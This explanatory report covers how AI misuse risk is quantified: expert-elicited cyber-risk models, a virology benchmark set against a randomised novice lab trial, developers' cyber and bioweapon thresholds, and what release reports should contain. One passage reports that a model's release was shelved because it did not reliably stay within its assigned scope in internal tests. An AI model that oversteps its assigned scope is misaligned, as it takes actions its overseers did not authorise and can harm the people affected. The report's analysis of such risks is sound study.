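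Experts estimated each uncertain factor at five levels of benchmark performance. They gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, they first answered alone, then discussed their answers and answered again. A computer then repeatedly drew a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values together, which produced a distribution of yearly losses. Each draw used the same expert's ranges for every factor, so a pessimistic expert's high estimates stayed together.

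This takes so much work that human experts did it for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. On the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. These gaps make it hard to put much trust in the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

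Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The other two showed less, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because narrow estimates leave out rare, expensive attacks. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5 per cent chance of costing $100 million, its average cost is about $6 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million lowers that average to about $1 million without meaning to claim that attacks have become less costly.

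No single factor explained most of the change across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of the change from the logarithm of its multiplier. For example, if AI made attempts 1.5 times as frequent and success twice as likely, total harm would triple, and the higher chance of success would account for 63 per cent of the change (ln 2 / ln 3). An evaluator who considered only the chance of success would miss the other 37 per cent.

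The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they leave out safeguards, and they don't describe how defenders would respond. The human experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

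Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They defend publishing the numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree, and they add that nuclear power and aviation also took decades to develop their methods. The argument is reasonable, and the pilot did expose a specific disagreement. For now, though, such risk models are better for choosing what to investigate next than for deciding whether to release an AI model.

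### A virology test and a laboratory trial

A randomised trial can measure the rise in success directly. Biology has both a trial and a benchmark, and at first sight they conflict.

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark that covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Of its 279 questions, 172 need images, so many evaluators use only the 107 text questions. Expert virologists scored 21.1 per cent on those, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, with ten runs each. The top score on the text questions more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released in April 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. If the expert baseline was the same 21.1 per cent, o3 scored about 42 per cent.

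*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran for eight weeks from June 2025 in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone and without instructions, using a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

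The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion of core tasks assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Novices succeeded 0.79 times as often with models as without them, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting their success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial had little power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

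Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. This analysis suggested that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the true effect is positive. It is weaker evidence than the planned test because the researchers turned to it in response to low completion rates. But other results also favoured the group with models, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

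The benchmark and the trial measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The benchmark presents a problem that an expert has already identified and described in technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice the problem, know what to ask and recognise a wrong answer. Two fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. Some of the limits came from the models themselves, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task.

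The trial also doesn't show that the benchmark is useless. A trained virologist might get much more from o3 than a novice did, and the trial included no virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the benchmark as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The trial didn't cover the whole process either, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and separated the steps so that nobody had to connect them.

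The trial gives a range for the change in success that can be used in the formula, but only for one kind of person and one set of models. The pooled analysis estimated that success on the three core tasks was 1.32 times as likely with the models as with the internet only, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the 6.6 per cent who succeeded with the internet only by these figures gives about 9 per cent, with a range of 5 to 16. Whether such a change matters depends on how many people would try, which the trial could not measure.

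The trial's models are now old, which limits the conclusions it can support. Participants had access to models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one of the obstacles they met, and people also get better at using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. No similar trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so the upper limit of 2.62 should not reassure anyone about current models.

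### Thresholds and the decision to release

Two entries in the AI RMF connect measurements to decisions. Under Map 1.5, an organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate, and under Manage 1.1 it decides whether development or deployment should proceed. Barrett and colleagues count both among their high-priority steps. They want developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, in numbers or words, that reflect what society considers unacceptable as well as the company's own tolerance.

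They also suggest a margin of safety between the threshold and the worst plausible failure. Suppose the company set a limit of $50 million a year for added harm from attacks on hospitals. Its best estimate of $37.5 million is under the limit, but the top of the range, $177 million, is well over it. To bring the top of the range down to $50 million, the company would have to improve its safeguards so that no more than about 7 per cent of attacks got past them, instead of 25 per cent.

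In practice, developers of the most advanced models set their thresholds in terms of capability. OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra are an example. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments.

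The wording reverses the usual burden of proof, so a developer acts before its evidence is complete. As with the cheap tests that trigger red teaming, a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger, provided the developer keeps testing.

OpenAI kept testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical, the first to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and build attacks that use them, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

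A Critical rating therefore required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it did not prevent release. In terms of the formula, OpenAI accepted a large rise in attackers' chance of success and relied on safeguards that only a small share of attackers would get past. The release decision then depends more on red teaming than on benchmarks, and it is hard to learn from a limited number of attacks how often a safeguard fails. The AI RMF calls for development and deployment to stop where catastrophic risks are present "until risks can be sufficiently managed". OpenAI's decision is compatible with this if the safeguards are good enough, but the framework does not define "sufficiently".

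The next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed for a different reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. This tendency can cause harm even if no criminal gets past a safeguard. The risk depends on how many tasks people give the model, how often it oversteps and how much damage results. If a model carried out ten million tasks a day and overstepped seriously in one in a million, there would be ten serious incidents a day.

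### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

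In the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Many novices in the laboratory trial resembled the people described in the CB-1 definition, and 2025 models helped them modestly at most. This result is compatible with Anthropic's classification, since Opus 5 is newer and a company may apply safeguards without waiting for proof.

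The judgement on CB-2 had already become difficult in June. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, concludes that the models do not cross the threshold but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had asked whether it could rule out CB-2, as OpenAI did for cyber capabilities, it might well have reached a different answer from the same evidence. Comparing two companies' thresholds therefore requires knowing which way each company decides when it is unsure.

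The wording of the threshold also matters. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2. The earlier definition covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The later one requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. On a plain reading, a model that saved such a team months of work without replacing its experts could meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

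### Developers as judges of their own thresholds

In these cases the developer wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned tests, interpreted the results and made the decision. Some of this is justified, because developers have the fullest access to a model and can act before anyone outside knows it exists. OpenAI reached its August conclusion the night before publishing it, and an outside body would probably have needed weeks. Both companies have also published commercially awkward conclusions, which is evidence that they don't always judge in their own favour.

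The main objection is that a developer may pay for only part of the harm a release causes. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million, and release would cause $300 million of expected harm, of which the developer would pay $20 million in damages. Release would cost the developer less than delay, but the total cost to everyone would be higher. This incentive can affect a close judgement, such as whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker, even when everyone involved is honest.

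Outsiders can only partly check such judgements from published evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion that this later model also stays below CB-2. The review notes how much the conclusion depends on labour-intensive evaluations. It found that the newest automated test for CB-2, an RNA sequence design task, dated from the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't easily repeat evaluations that rely on scarce experts, so reviewers have to take more of the result on trust.

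Developers are also poorly placed to judge several of the factors. They know a good deal about a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, but police, intelligence agencies and insurers know more about how many people attempt an attack and what it costs. This is a practical reason to involve governments, even if nobody doubts the developers' motives. Developers could reasonably keep most of the testing and the power to stop a release, while an independent body has a say in how the highest thresholds are worded and whether a model has crossed them. Embedded evaluators could provide some of this independent judgment if they can publish what they find.

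### What a report has to contain

An outsider can check a developer's conclusion only if the report includes every step between the test and the decision. The examples in the table continue the invented case of the hospital attacks.

| Part of the argument | What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who causes the harm, and how | A gang with ordinary paid access encrypts a hospital's files |
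| Test | Model version, safeguards on or off, tools, budget and any cheating | Final version, safeguards off, $20 per puzzle |
| Result | Results for each item and the margin of error | 40 of 100 puzzles; interval 31% to 50% |
| Meaning of the result | Who turned the score into a rise in success, each person's estimate and their reasons | Five experts; estimates from 1 to 6 points |
| Safeguards | The red team's time and access, and every successful attack | Two weeks against the finished service |
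| Other factors | Sources and ranges for attackers, attempts and damage | 25 to 100 gangs, from police records |
| Threshold | Its wording, the date it was set, the margin and any later changes | $50 million a year, set before training |
| Decision | Who made it, what else they considered and what would reopen it | Release delayed until safeguards improve |
| Unmeasured risks | Each risk and why nobody measured it | Attacks that take months: no time before release |

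With this information, readers can replace any value they doubt. Someone who thinks half of all attacks would get past the safeguards can redo the calculation and get $75 million instead of $37.5 million. By contrast, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons as "limited", and acknowledges uncertainty. The caution is welcome, but readers can't test that description without knowing how much help would have counted as significant.

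Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave out details such as security vulnerabilities from what they publish, especially if auditors can see them. They also recommend that developers document which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. For the hospital attacks, the company could publish the number of successful attacks on its safeguards and show those attacks only to an auditor.

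A report also needs a dated record of changes, because tests change after release. OpenAI (2026) includes one in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The 22 September entry notes that OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Barrett and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which events should lead to a new assessment, such as a safeguard that stops working as expected or the discovery of a new capability.

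The company did not test attacks that take months (the last row of the table), so the $37.5 million total excludes them, although they might be the most damaging kind. The total is therefore a subtotal for the risks the company measured, and the report should label it that way next to the threshold.
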